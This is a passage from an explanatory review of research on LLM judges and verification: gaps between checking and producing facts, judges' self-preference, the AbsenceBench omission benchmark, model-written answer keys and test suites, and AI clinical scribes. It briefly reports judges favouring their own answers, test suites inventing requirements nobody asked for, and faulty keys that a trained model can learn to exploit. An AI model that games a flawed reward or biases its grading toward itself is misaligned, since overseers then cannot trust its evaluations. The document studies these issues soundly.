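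Davidson and colleagues make the most detailed case that checking is easier than producing, in a study of how models learn facts. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating them. At intervals they asked each model to produce the fact ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?"), to confirm it, and to reject a false version. None of the training sentences were phrased as these questions.

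Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them, though in most models the gap closed with more training. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy. One explanation they offer is that a verdict involves a smaller choice of words. Another is that learning the boundary between true and false statements generally requires less than learning the whole range of possible statements.

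When new training sentences gave one of the facts a different answer, the models switched to generating the new answer but, when verifying, accepted both the new answer and the old one. A judge with this weakness would pass outdated answers as well as current ones.

The gap appeared in commercial models too. Davidson and colleagues asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

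After correcting for guessing, the judge leads the answerer by roughly 18 points, compared with 34 points between the judge's balanced accuracy of 84% and the answerer's 50%. The correction matters because a judge that guesses gets 50%, while a model that guesses the final score of a basketball game gets almost nothing. The judge covered 34 of the 50 points between guessing and a perfect score, or 68%, while the answerer's score on the same basis is still about 50%.

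More reasoning did not remove the gap. Overall accuracy stayed about the same on both tasks. More reasoning made the OpenAI models more willing to accept both true and false statements, but it reduced the Gemini models' bias towards acceptance. Smaller versions of the models had larger gaps, and they tended to be better at still accepting true statements than at still rejecting false ones.

These results are compatible with Bandyopadhyay's because the experiments differ in two ways. One is whether the model has the source passage. A model answering from memory has to recall the score, so a proposed score helps by giving it something to recognise. If the passage is in the prompt, the model can find the score there, and a proposed answer helps much less.

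The wrong answers also came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues made theirs by altering correct answers, and a model could reject some altered scores with only a vague memory of who won and by how much. Bandyopadhyay's models had to reject their own mistakes, which they had already given as answers once. Davidson and colleagues show how much the choice of wrong answers can matter, using questions about the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Models were noticeably worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

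The TriviaQA result fits less well, since answering from memory should favour the judge. The reason may be that trivia questions mostly concern well-known facts. Davidson and colleagues found that the gap closes for facts that appear often in the training data. Once it has closed, a judge's tendency to accept wrong answers could easily leave the model worse at judging than at answering.

### A model's own answers and other models' answers

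A model that grades its own work might also favour it, which researchers call self-preference. This is easy to overstate, because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates favouritism from correct judgement by using tasks with objectively correct answers. It counts a model's preference for its own answer as legitimate if that answer is better and harmful if it is worse.

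Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference remained, especially on questions the judge had answered poorly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they showed more harmful self-preference than weaker models did.

Even the harmful kind may not involve favouritism. If a model wrongly concludes that 11 apples are left, it will prefer an answer of 11 over an answer of 17, whoever wrote them. To distinguish favouritism from this kind of error, a study would have to show that the model prefers its own 11 more strongly than it prefers another model's 11, or more strongly than an equally mistaken judge does.

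Style may also influence judges' decisions. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) had eight models judge pairs of answers to mathematics problems. The judges tended to choose the stronger model's answer even when it was wrong. Simple features of the language alone, such as the order of parts of speech, predicted 70% of their decisions. This suggests the judges were partly responding to how a competent answer sounds, which would lead a strong model to favour its own answers and those of similarly strong models.

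Style has less room to affect a judge's grade when answers are very short. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested models on questions whose answers come from a given text and found no self-preference when the same model answered and judged. Its judges' grades had a correlation of 0.85 with human judgments, compared with 0.17 for exact matching.

*CSWBench* (2026) uses GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge stories that mix languages. On a subset also used for human validation, GPT-5.6-Sol rated its own stories and those of two other GPT models more favourably than stories from other families, with no clear difference between its own and those of the other two. Stopping a model from judging its own stories would therefore not be enough to remove the bias, so the researchers also recalculated the scores of all GPT stories without GPT judges.

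A judge from another family avoids that preference, but it may still approve too much. The over-accepting judges in Lin's study were all grading other models' answers. Those in the AICET study were mostly grading other models' feedback, since each of the 14 models evaluated feedback from all 14.

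## Finding deleted lines with the original at hand

Most of the answers in those experiments were too short to leave anything out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests only for omissions. A model gets a document and a copy with some lines deleted, and it has to list the missing lines. This is about as easy as finding an omission can be, because the model has the complete original, the surviving lines keep their wording and order, and nobody has to decide whether a missing line was important.

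The benchmark has 4,302 pairs of documents, each an original and a copy with lines deleted. The poems come from a Project Gutenberg collection and run from 100 to 1,000 lines. The number sequences are artificial and rise, fall or appear in random order, with steps of 1, 4, 7 or 13. The remaining documents are pull requests from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request proposes a change to a program and shows which lines to add or remove. Fu and colleagues deleted about a tenth of the lines from each poem and sequence. In the pull requests, they deleted only lines marked as added or removed, and only those that appeared once. Each pair averages about 5,000 tokens, well within the 32,000 or more that every tested model can supposedly handle.

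The score is F1, calculated on all the lines pooled. If a tenth of the lines were missing, a model that copied out the whole original would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 18%.

The table gives F1 in percent for some of the models. "Reasoning" means that the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
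| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Numbers were the easiest for most models, perhaps because a gap in a rising or falling sequence is visible without the original. If the step is 4, for example, 117 followed by 125 shows that 121 is missing. Pull requests were the hardest for the best models, but the scores on them were oddly close. GPT-4o did almost as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, though it was far behind on the other two kinds, so something other than general ability seems to be limiting the scores on pull requests.

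### Deleted lines and inserted lines

Models are very good at the similar-sounding needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a tester hides an out-of-place sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. Mixtral gets a perfect score on that test with texts of the same length, but when asked to find the lines deleted from poems, it did worse than it would have by copying out every poem in full.

The needle test usually has one needle, while a long poem in AbsenceBench may have a hundred missing lines. To make the comparison fairer, Fu and colleagues inserted text from a Harry Potter dataset into poems and pull requests about as often as they had deleted lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored close to 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the pull requests. The same three models averaged 39% on deletions from poems and pull requests.

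The difference is large, but the comparison favours insertions, because text from Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a piece of code even to a reader who has never seen the original. A deletion usually shows only when the reader compares the two versions. A stricter test would insert lines that fit, such as lines from another poem by the same author. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the text being missing and how much from having to compare versions.

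### Length, the share deleted, and reasoning

Fu and colleagues then deleted a random share of the lines, from none to half. Scores were clearly lower for longer poems. Averaged over the same three models, length accounted for 55% of the variation in F1 on poems, 19% on numbers and 8% on pull requests. The effect appeared below 5,000 tokens, whereas in the needle test length starts to matter only above about 100,000.

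Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavy deletion leaves more gaps of several consecutive lines. Once a model finds the start of such a gap, it can copy from the original until it reaches a line that survived, whereas with isolated deletions it has to stop and start again for each one.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the model were equally good at both. Suppose it lists every missing line along with five that aren't missing. If 50 lines are missing, its F1 is 95%. If only 5 are missing, the same five mistakes lower its F1 to 67%. The explanation about gaps is still plausible, and it matters for judges because a mostly careful summary is likely to have a few scattered omissions rather than one large one.

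Reasoning helped a little, raising Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, though Claude's score on the poems fell slightly. It used about 8,000 extra tokens per problem. Gemini's reasoning was on average 5.7 times as long as the original document, and Fu and colleagues suspect that models were reconstructing the document to find what was missing. That would be the same strategy as repeating an extraction to check a list of medicines.

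Placing the instructions after the two documents instead of before them also lowered Claude's score on the poems from 78.8% to 66.1%, and lowered the other two models' scores on poems and numbers. Presumably, a model that gets the instructions first can look for missing lines as it reads. Fu and colleagues tried only these two arrangements, so a better prompt might have raised the scores.

### The attention explanation

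Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to attention. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a key, which works roughly like a label. To produce the next token, the model forms a query and draws mostly on the earlier tokens whose keys match it best. A query can match the keys of an inserted line, but a deleted line has no keys in the copy for the model to attend to.

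If this is right, giving the model something to attend to should help. Fu and colleagues therefore put a placeholder wherever they had deleted a line. They tried a row of ten underscores and the phrase "missing line" in angle brackets, and the phrase worked better. The next table shows F1 in percent without and with the phrase.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
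| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 → 87.4 | 91.4 → 97.7 | 35.7 → 64.9 | 66.9 → 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 → 50.4 | 45.0 → 59.2 | 31.3 → 46.8 | 35.5 → 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 → 60.7 | 58.7 → 78.9 | 29.0 → 46.8 | 40.2 → 62.1 |

The attention account predicted these big improvements, but so would almost any other account, because the placeholder makes the task easier in several ways. It shows where each missing line belongs and how many lines to list. It also keeps the two versions aligned, so that the fortieth line of the copy still corresponds to the fortieth line of the original. The same help would make it easier for a person to compare two long poems, even though people don't read by matching queries to keys. A useful control would be to tell the model how many lines are missing but not where. If that alone raised scores a good deal, much of the benefit would have little to do with attention.

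GPT-4.1-mini scored only 52.1% even when a placeholder marked every gap. It is unlikely to have missed the placeholders. More likely, it had trouble finding the right line in the original or copying it out, and the same trouble must have lowered its score when there were no placeholders.

A more basic problem with the explanation is that the deleted line still has keys in the original, and the copy has a join where line 41 runs straight into line 43. A model could attend to both and detect that lines 41 and 43 are adjacent only in the copy. Models may find that comparison difficult, but this is a narrower claim than saying there is nothing to attend to. Fu and colleagues are also inconsistent about how much they have established. They refer to a "fundamental limitation" in their abstract, but in their discussion they offer an initial hypothesis about at least one aspect of the problem.

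Whatever the reason placeholders work, they can't help a judge find omissions, because someone must already know where an omission is to put a placeholder there.

A judge could instead go through the original line by line and ask whether each line is in the copy. This replaces one open question with a series of yes-or-no questions, but it needs one for every line.

### A program that never misses a line

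An ordinary computer program solves this task perfectly in a single pass. It starts by comparing the first lines of the two versions. If they match, it moves down one line in each. If they don't, the line in the original is missing from the copy, so the program records it and moves down in the original only. If a poem repeats a line and one of the repeats is deleted, the program may not identify which one, but it still reports the right words. Programmers use more elaborate versions of this method every day to compare files.

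Finding the deleted lines takes one pass through the texts, so the low scores reflect a weakness in the models rather than the difficulty of the problem. For the same reason, P versus NP is not relevant here.

A model that can run code could write this program in a few lines, and using it would eliminate the failure. *AbsenceBench* does not measure this, but current models could very likely do it. In *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote all the software needed to run AbsenceBench, from loading the documents to scoring the answers, which is a much bigger job.

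Comparing lines with a program works only when the remaining text keeps its original wording. If a summary turns "started on 5 mg of ramipril" into "began blood pressure treatment", the program will report the original line as missing, along with nearly every other line in the source. A language model or a person then has to decide whether the meaning is still there.

### Whether newer models do better

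The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's project page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, covers 14 models and still ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first with 71.2%, so it doesn't show how well the models of 2026 perform.

Benjelloun and colleagues more recently studied whether agents can reproduce published experiments. One of their tests was to rerun AbsenceBench with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. With prompts from the original paper, the model scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers and 44.7% on pull requests, an average of 81.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning had averaged 69.6%.

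The improvement on poems may be partly due to how Benjelloun and colleagues ran the test. Their first full run had an F1 of only 71.3% over all lines pooled, which they attributed to the model losing track of its instructions in long prompts. After they split the work into chunks of 80 rows, added checks that the output was complete and in order, and reran some chunks, the pooled F1 rose to 96.1%. This is higher than the average of 81.1% because the poems contribute far more missing lines than the pull requests do. They also used 3,278 examples, fewer than the full benchmark. Still, a score of 98.6% on poems is hard to reconcile with a fundamental limitation of attention, unless Claude 4 Sonnet works very differently from its predecessors.

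On pull requests, Claude 4 Sonnet found 99.9% of the missing lines, but its precision was 28.8% because it listed about 13 lines per pull request when fewer than 4 were missing. A judge like this would catch nearly every omission, but most of its reports would be false alarms. With a more general prompt that did not direct it to the changed lines, it listed 26 lines and its F1 fell to 23.4%. Other models may have had the same problem, which would help to explain why their scores on pull requests were so similar and why Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained so much from placeholders that showed how many lines to list.

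On poems and numbers, the gap has nearly closed for at least one model, provided someone manages the run carefully. On code, the problem has changed from missing omissions to reporting too many. The strongest models of 2026 may well do better on all three, but neither the leaderboard nor this rerun can confirm it.

A follow-up from September 2026 suggests what makes the task harder again. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, classify tasks by how the number of comparisons grows with the amount of text. If two versions of a passage have their sentences in the same order, finding the deletions takes about one comparison per sentence. If both versions are shuffled, any sentence in one could match any sentence in the other. For 90 sentences, that is up to 8,100 comparisons instead of 90. (A program can avoid most of them by sorting the sentences first, but only if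 matching sentences have identical wording.)

Singhal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on each of 22 tasks, including ordered and shuffled versions of the deletion task. They note that scattered single deletions are hard to find and large continuous gaps are easy, which supports Fu's explanation of why fewer deletions lead to lower scores. As the text grew from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, average scores fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks where the number of comparisons grows in proportion to length, which include ordered deletion. On tasks where the number of comparisons grows faster than length, including shuffled deletion, the average fell from 0.85 to 0.51.

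They also tried a form of attention that needs less compute, in which separate passages mostly can't attend to one another while the model reads them. Scores barely changed on the ordered task but fell on the shuffled one. This fits the idea that the difficulty is more in comparing passages than in attending to a gap.

Summaries and clinical notes rearrange what they take from the source, so finding an omission in them is more like the shuffled task. They also change the wording, and *One note in three* (2026) reports that LLM judges do little better than chance at detecting content missing from clinical notes.

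## Answer keys written by models

A model looking for deleted lines has the whole original to compare with, but someone checking an answer key often has no complete version. Suppose a school exercise asks pupils to fill in a blank, and the key should list every acceptable word. If the key omits one, a pupil who writes that word loses the mark, and the checker has no fuller list that would show the omission.

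Developers now have models write answer keys, along with test suites for computer programs and rubrics for grading other models. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues measured how well models do this work by comparing two tasks. In judging, the model decides whether a single candidate belongs to the set of acceptable answers, as it does when grading one answer to a question. In listing, it writes out the whole set, as it does when writing an answer key.

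### Judging a word and listing the words

In the main experiment, each of 240 items has a list of 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". With the judging prompt, the model decides whether each word fits the rule, one word at a time. With the listing prompt, it sees all 15 words and lists every one that fits. A program can compute the correct set exactly, so scoring needs no LLM judge.

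Take the double-letter rule and these words: balloon, basket, candle, coffee, garden, hammock, harvest, letter, orchid, planet, pocket, rabbit, silver, thistle, window. The correct set, S*, has five members: balloon, coffee, hammock, letter and rabbit. Suppose the model lists balloon, coffee, letter and basket. Its list, Ŝ, has four words, of which three are right. The score is

F1 = 2 × |Ŝ ∩ S*| / (|Ŝ| + |S*|) = 2 × 3 / (4 + 5) ≈ 0.67

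where |Ŝ ∩ S*| is the number of words in both sets. Now suppose the same model answers 15 separate questions, saying yes to all five correct words and also to basket. Collecting the yeses gives an F1 of 2 × 5 / (6 + 5), or about 0.91, so the model judges better than it lists by 0.24.

The real differences were about that size. The table shows F1 for the Qwen2.5 family of open models, which differ mainly in their number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). For the last column, each model wrote the rule as a Python function, and a computer ran it on the 15 words.

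| Parameters | Listing | Judging | Difference | Rule as code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.340 | 0.999 |
| 7 billion | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.252 | 0.978 |
| 14 billion | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.286 | 0.999 |
| 72 billion | 0.483 | 0.769 | 0.286 | not tested |

Larger models were better at both tasks, but they were still worse at listing than at the other task. The difference varied between model families. It was 0.04 for Mistral 7B, 0.13 and 0.19 for two Llama models, and 0.34 for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters.

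Language models read tokens and don't directly see letters, which probably explains why even the judging scores for spelling are poor. A version with whole numbers avoids this problem, using the rules "is even", "is divisible by 3", "is greater than 50" and "is prime". Judging scored between 0.94 and 1.00, and listing between 0.66 and 0.79. So the models could apply the rules almost perfectly to single numbers, but they still left out or wrongly added several when they had to write the list.

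Chen and colleagues take the scores for code as proof that the models can specify the set and fail only at producing its members. That seems right, but the function was easy to write because the prompt stated the rule. The model only had to translate it into Python, and the computer did all the checking. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a model could work out the rule from examples, which is closer to what the writer of a real answer key has to do.

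In one variant, the model had to write yes or no for each of the 15 words in a single reply. The 72-billion model scored 0.714 this way, almost the same as the 0.718 it got from separate questions, compared with 0.483 for a free list. At that size, nearly all the loss came from letting the model choose which words to mention. The 14-billion model gained less, going from 0.475 to 0.590. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) offers a plausible reason. A model writing a free list has no principled way to tell when the list is complete, so it would miss items even with unlimited space. With a form that has a line for every candidate, the model doesn't have to decide when to stop.

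In a side experiment by Chen and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model listed wrong words about as often as it left out correct ones, although they call omission the dominant error. The model listed 5.49 words on average, when the correct sets averaged 4.89, and it scored 0.417. Those averages imply that roughly 2.2 of the listed words were right and 3.3 were wrong, while 2.7 correct words were missing.

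The third kind of material was synonyms. Given a definition and an example sentence, the model had to either list every word with that meaning or judge words one at a time. The answers came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Judging beat listing by 0.18 to 0.60 here, but WordNet is incomplete, so a model can lose marks for a good synonym. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", WordNet gives archetype, original and pilot. The 14-billion-parameter model missed pilot, but it also lost marks for prototype, which many teachers would accept.

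### Test suites, and what reasoning changes

All of those results come from models that answered without reasoning first. GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 for listing words and 0.932 for judging them, a difference of 0.259. With reasoning, it scored 0.976 and 0.984, and the remaining difference of 0.008 could easily be due to chance. For Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning reduced the difference from 0.080 to 0.035. Presumably, reasoning lets the model go through the words one by one before it writes the list. Turning reasoning on is therefore an easy and nearly complete solution for lists that follow a simple rule.

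Code, the fourth kind of material, has no such rule. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected outputs. It rejects any program that fails a single test, so it defines a set of acceptable programs without listing them. Chen and colleagues collected 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions to 164 problems from the HumanEval+ benchmark. The models judged single solutions with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90. The test suites that the four Qwen models wrote from the problem descriptions rejected at least 94% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. Results were similar on a second benchmark of 378 problems.

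Most of the bad suites contained invented requirements or wrong expected outputs. One problem asks for a function that separates groups of brackets and doesn't mention malformed input. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote a test that required an error message for such input, so the suite rejected the benchmark's official solution. Of that model's 164 suites, 115 ran properly but rejected the official solution in this way. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined a sample of 100 invalid model-written tests and found that 28 required behaviour nobody had asked for. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that about half of the tests generated by newer models still fail, perhaps mainly because of wrong expected outputs.

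The comparison with judging is harsh on test suites, though, because one wrong test makes the whole suite count as wrong. If a suite has ten tests and each expected output has an independent 90% chance of being right, only 35% of suites will be entirely right. A judge that was right about 90% of single solutions would look far better, even though each of its judgments would be as likely to be wrong as each expected output.

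Errors in test suites also differ from a word missing from an answer key. When a suite wrongly rejects a correct program, the cause is a test that someone can read and challenge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and don't use the code results as evidence that omissions are hard to see.

Reasoning helped Opus but not GPT-5.1. On 80 of the problems, it raised the F1 of Opus's suites from 0.650 to 0.864 and cut the gap with judging from 0.274 to 0.096. For GPT-5.1, F1 fell from 0.558 to 0.477 and the gap grew from 0.309 to 0.441, but the intervals overlap, so this doesn't show that reasoning made its suites worse.

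Models can do much better when they write general conditions instead of particular expected outputs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), models wrote logical conditions that must hold before and after a program runs. For 106 of 110 programs, these were equivalent to an expert's, and existing tests exposed the other four. Chen and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which models were better at writing an expected result for a test than at recognising which expected results were correct. They think this is compatible with their own findings because a single expectation is much less to write than a complete set. That may be so, but the earlier result also means that judging is not always easier than writing, even for single items.

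### Reviewing a key

The usual remedy for a doubtful key is to have a model review it. Chen and colleagues tested this with keys for 240 synonym questions. Each reviewer saw three versions of a key: one intact, one with two plausible wrong words added, and one with two correct words deleted. The reviewer had to say which words to remove and which to add. A planted word counted as caught only if the reviewer removed it, and a deleted word counted as recovered only if the reviewer named it.

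| Reviewer | Planted words caught | Deleted words recovered | Removals per intact key | Additions per intact key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught planted words about six to seven times as often as they recovered deleted ones. They suggested additions, but rarely the right word. They also removed words that belonged in the key. The 7B model deleted about two words from every intact key, which had only three to eight, so it must have caught some of the planted words by luck.

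For the 72B model, the ratio fell to 2.3, but mainly because the model added so many words. If it added wrong words to damaged keys as often as to intact ones, only about one addition in eight was right. Some of the others may also have been good synonyms, since WordNet has gaps. Accepting all the model's suggestions would recover 38% of the missing words but also add many doubtful ones.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-5.1 as the reviewer, on synonyms and on 114 of the word lists. For the word lists, the reviewer had the rule and all 15 candidates, so every missing word was in the prompt. It caught 94% of the planted words and recovered 64% of the deleted ones. These raw rates are much more balanced than before, but the reviewer also removed something from 64% of intact keys and added something to 54%. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 0.30 for planted words and 0.09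 for deleted ones, and the interval around 0.09 includes zero. For synonyms, the corresponding figures were 0.20 and −0.27.

Chen and colleagues conclude that they can't distinguish this reviewer's detection of omissions on the word lists from its false-alarm rate. But subtracting the false-alarm rate from the recovery rate seems too severe, because a recovery requires the exact missing word, while any added word counts as a false alarm. If the reviewer added one random word to 54% of the keys, choosing from about ten absent candidates, it would add a particular missing word only about 5% of the time. GPT-5.1's recovery rate of 64% therefore can't be mostly luck. The false alarms still matter, because when a reviewer adds words to more than half of all complete keys, an addition is poor evidence that a key was incomplete.

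The same team also ran a system that wrote English exercises for schools, and a commercial LLM judge marked them. In the answer keys to fill-in-the-blank exercises, the judge diagnosed 316 omissions and 33 unwanted extras. The ratio is rough because the judge repeated only a quarter of its fail verdicts when it marked exercises of this type again.

In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had other models grade a sample of these exercises. GPT-5.1 rejected 13 fill-in exercises that the commercial judge had passed, 12 of them because it considered the key incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 31, 18 of them for that reason. The models that wrote the exercises had reasoning switched on, so reasoning apparently doesn't prevent omissions when no compact rule defines the answers. The judges may have been able to notice incomplete keys, but they agreed only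 weakly about which exercises were acceptable, and no human expert resolved their disagreements.

The exercise-writing system included a hostile review, in which the model attacked its own draft. In a small audit of one grade, unwanted answers fell from 8 to 3 as the developers added rules against them, while omissions rose from 2 to 4. This is weak evidence, because only 10 to 12 exercises failed per round, but it is what one would expect if a review is better at deleting words than at finding missing ones.

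### What a perfect judge could not certify

Chen and colleagues argue that even a judge that never made a mistake about any word it considered couldn't solve this.

The earlier key listed balloon, coffee, letter and basket. With four questions, one per entry, a perfect judge can find that basket doesn't belong. In general, it can find every wrong entry in a key this way.

To find omissions, the judge has to ask about words that aren't on the key, and here there are eleven. Suppose it asks about ten of them and never thinks of rabbit. It would have received exactly the same answers if rabbit belonged to the set and if it didn't. The judge therefore can't rule out that rabbit is missing. (The argument assumes that the judge learns about the set only by asking about particular words. A person who knows the rule can see at once that rabbit belongs.)

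Let V be the set of all possible candidates and Ŝ the key, so that |V \ Ŝ| is the number of candidates outside the key. If the judge asks about fewer than |V \ Ŝ| of them, at least one remains untested. Two possible correct sets, one with that candidate and one without it, then fit all the judge's information. The judge can therefore certify that the key is complete only by asking about every candidate outside it. This is easy for 15 words, would be very laborious for all English words, and is impossible for all possible computer programs.

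Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, makes the same point about mathematics. Substituting 2 into x² = 2x confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't reveal that 0 is one too. Factoring the equation gives both solutions and proves that there are no others. Yin argues that such a guarantee is possible only when a problem has a suitable formal description, which medical diagnosis and fact-checking lack.

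The argument is sound, but Chen and colleagues point out that it applies equally to people and shows only that nobody can certify that a key is complete. A reviewer might still notice an omission, for example by thinking of "rabbit". Someone who knew that the set had five members would also see that a key with three correct words was incomplete, but would still have to find the other two.

Most people who use a judge would settle for reasonable confidence, and testing a random sample of the unlisted candidates can sometimes provide it. If 1% of those candidates belong on the key, testing 300 will find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if the key is missing only one word out of 100,000 candidates, 300 tests have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

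The argument also doesn't explain GPT-5.1's false alarms on the word lists, because the reviewer had all 15 candidates in the prompt and needed at most 15 checks. Its errors there were more like the trouble models have with deleted lines, where a complete check is short but models still don't do it reliably.

### Keys as training rewards

A faulty key can do more harm when it is used to train other models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program rewards the answers that match a key, and training makes those answers more likely. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that if the key lacks a correct answer, training penalises the model for an answer it should reward. If the key contains a wrong answer, training rewards the model for giving it.

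Chen and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy from using a model-written key by training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in pairs of runs that differed only in the key. One run used a key written by the 14-billion-parameter model, and the other used the reference key. In the cleaner experiment, the model had to give a whole number that fitted a rule, such as "between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or by 5". The model-written key was good, with a recall of 0.926 and a precision of 0.987. On new rules, models trained with it were right 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for those trained with the exact key. Models trained with the exact key did better in all six pairs, by 0.1 to 3.2 points.

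For synonyms, the model-written keys contained only about half of the correct words, and the score was 72.6% with them, against 91.1% with the WordNet key. This 18.5-point gap overstates the harm from the model-written keys, because WordNet was also used for the final marking. Still, using a larger model did not prevent the problem. The 72-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.0% before training to 70.1% after training on the model-written key.

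Much of the damage seems to have come from wrong words on the keys rather than missing ones. The trained 3-billion-parameter model mostly gave common words, which the keys usually included, so only about 12% of its correct answers went unrewarded. Before training, about a quarter of the rewarded answers were wrong by WordNet's standard. After training, 18% were still wrong, compared with 4% with the WordNet key. Chen and colleagues had predicted that training would suppress correct answers missing from the key, but it didn't, at least in one pass through the data.

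Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) found in arithmetic experiments that consistently rejecting some correct answers affects training much as random errors do, while consistently accepting some wrong answers can stall progress or make performance collapse. Gupta and Joshi (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and took a similar view of accepting wrong answers that a model can learn to exploit.

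An incomplete key may therefore do limited harm when it is used to train a model to give one correct answer, provided it includes the usual ones. But when the key is used to grade pupils, a pupil who writes an uncommon correct answer can be marked wrong because the key omits it.

### What repaired the keys

Because the models were better at judging words than at listing them, Chen and colleagues expected that they could repair their own lists. They had each model write ten lists with some randomness, pooled the words, and had the model judge each one. Overall, this did no better than writing one list. F1 was lower for three of the four model sizes and slightly higher for the fourth. (The paper labels these results as coming from the word lists, but the scores match the synonym task, so some of the apparent errors may be good synonyms.) The ten lists together contained at most 55% of the correct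 words, and judging can't recover a word that no list contains. The models were also poor at rejecting their own wrong words.

Rewording the prompt helped a little. The best of four prompts raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 for listing words from 0.475 to 0.572, still well below its 0.761 for judging.

A simple filter for test suites runs a solution already known to be correct and discards any suite that rejects it. Among the Qwen models, the filter lowered the share of correct solutions that the suites rejected from between 58% and 81% to about 5% or less, but only 20% to 39% of the suites remained.

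Many of the suites that failed the filter could be repaired, because the model had chosen good inputs but miscalculated what the program should return. Chen and colleagues ran the known solution on those inputs and replaced each wrong expected output with the real one. This raised the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's suites that passed the filter from 21% to 69%, and the suites still caught about 95% of wrong solutions. The repaired suites wrongly rejected more solutions when those came from models of other families, between 7.5% and 16% depending on the model.

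Both methods need a correct solution, which developers often lack. The filter would also help much less with a list of synonyms. One wrong test can make a suite reject every correct program, so running a single known solution exposes the error. But a list of synonyms can include the one word the developer already knows, and so pass the filter, while missing all the others.

The remedies that worked all supplied something to check against: a rule that a program could apply, a line for every candidate, or a solution already known to be correct. Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested were better at judging a given candidate than at listing candidates. For single items, this supports the assumption that checking is easier than producing. The results undercut that assumption for completeness, because a judge can't approve or reject a word until someone has thought of it.

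## Judges of AI-written clinical notes

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note from it. When an LLM judge is given the transcript along with the note, every fact the note should contain is somewhere in its prompt, whereas a reviewer of an answer key has to think of a missing word before suggesting it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026 by Sebastian Fox and three colleagues, tests whether judges with the transcript can find what a note leaves out.

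### How often scribes leave things out

Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three earlier audits of AI-written notes. These percentages are shares of errors, so they don't measure how many notes have omissions.

*One note in three*, a companion paper, measures how many notes contain faults. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had a panel of models verify the suspected faults in the 565 resulting notes. The panel confirmed at least one fault in 31.3% of the notes and at least one omission in 87 notes (about 15%). The largest group of faults was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. Commissions could also be serious, as when two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

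These rates depend heavily on the standard that reviewers apply. Under different review instructions, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%. A good note is much shorter than the conversation it records, so reviewers have to decide which facts belong in it before they can count any as missing.

### Who ran the test

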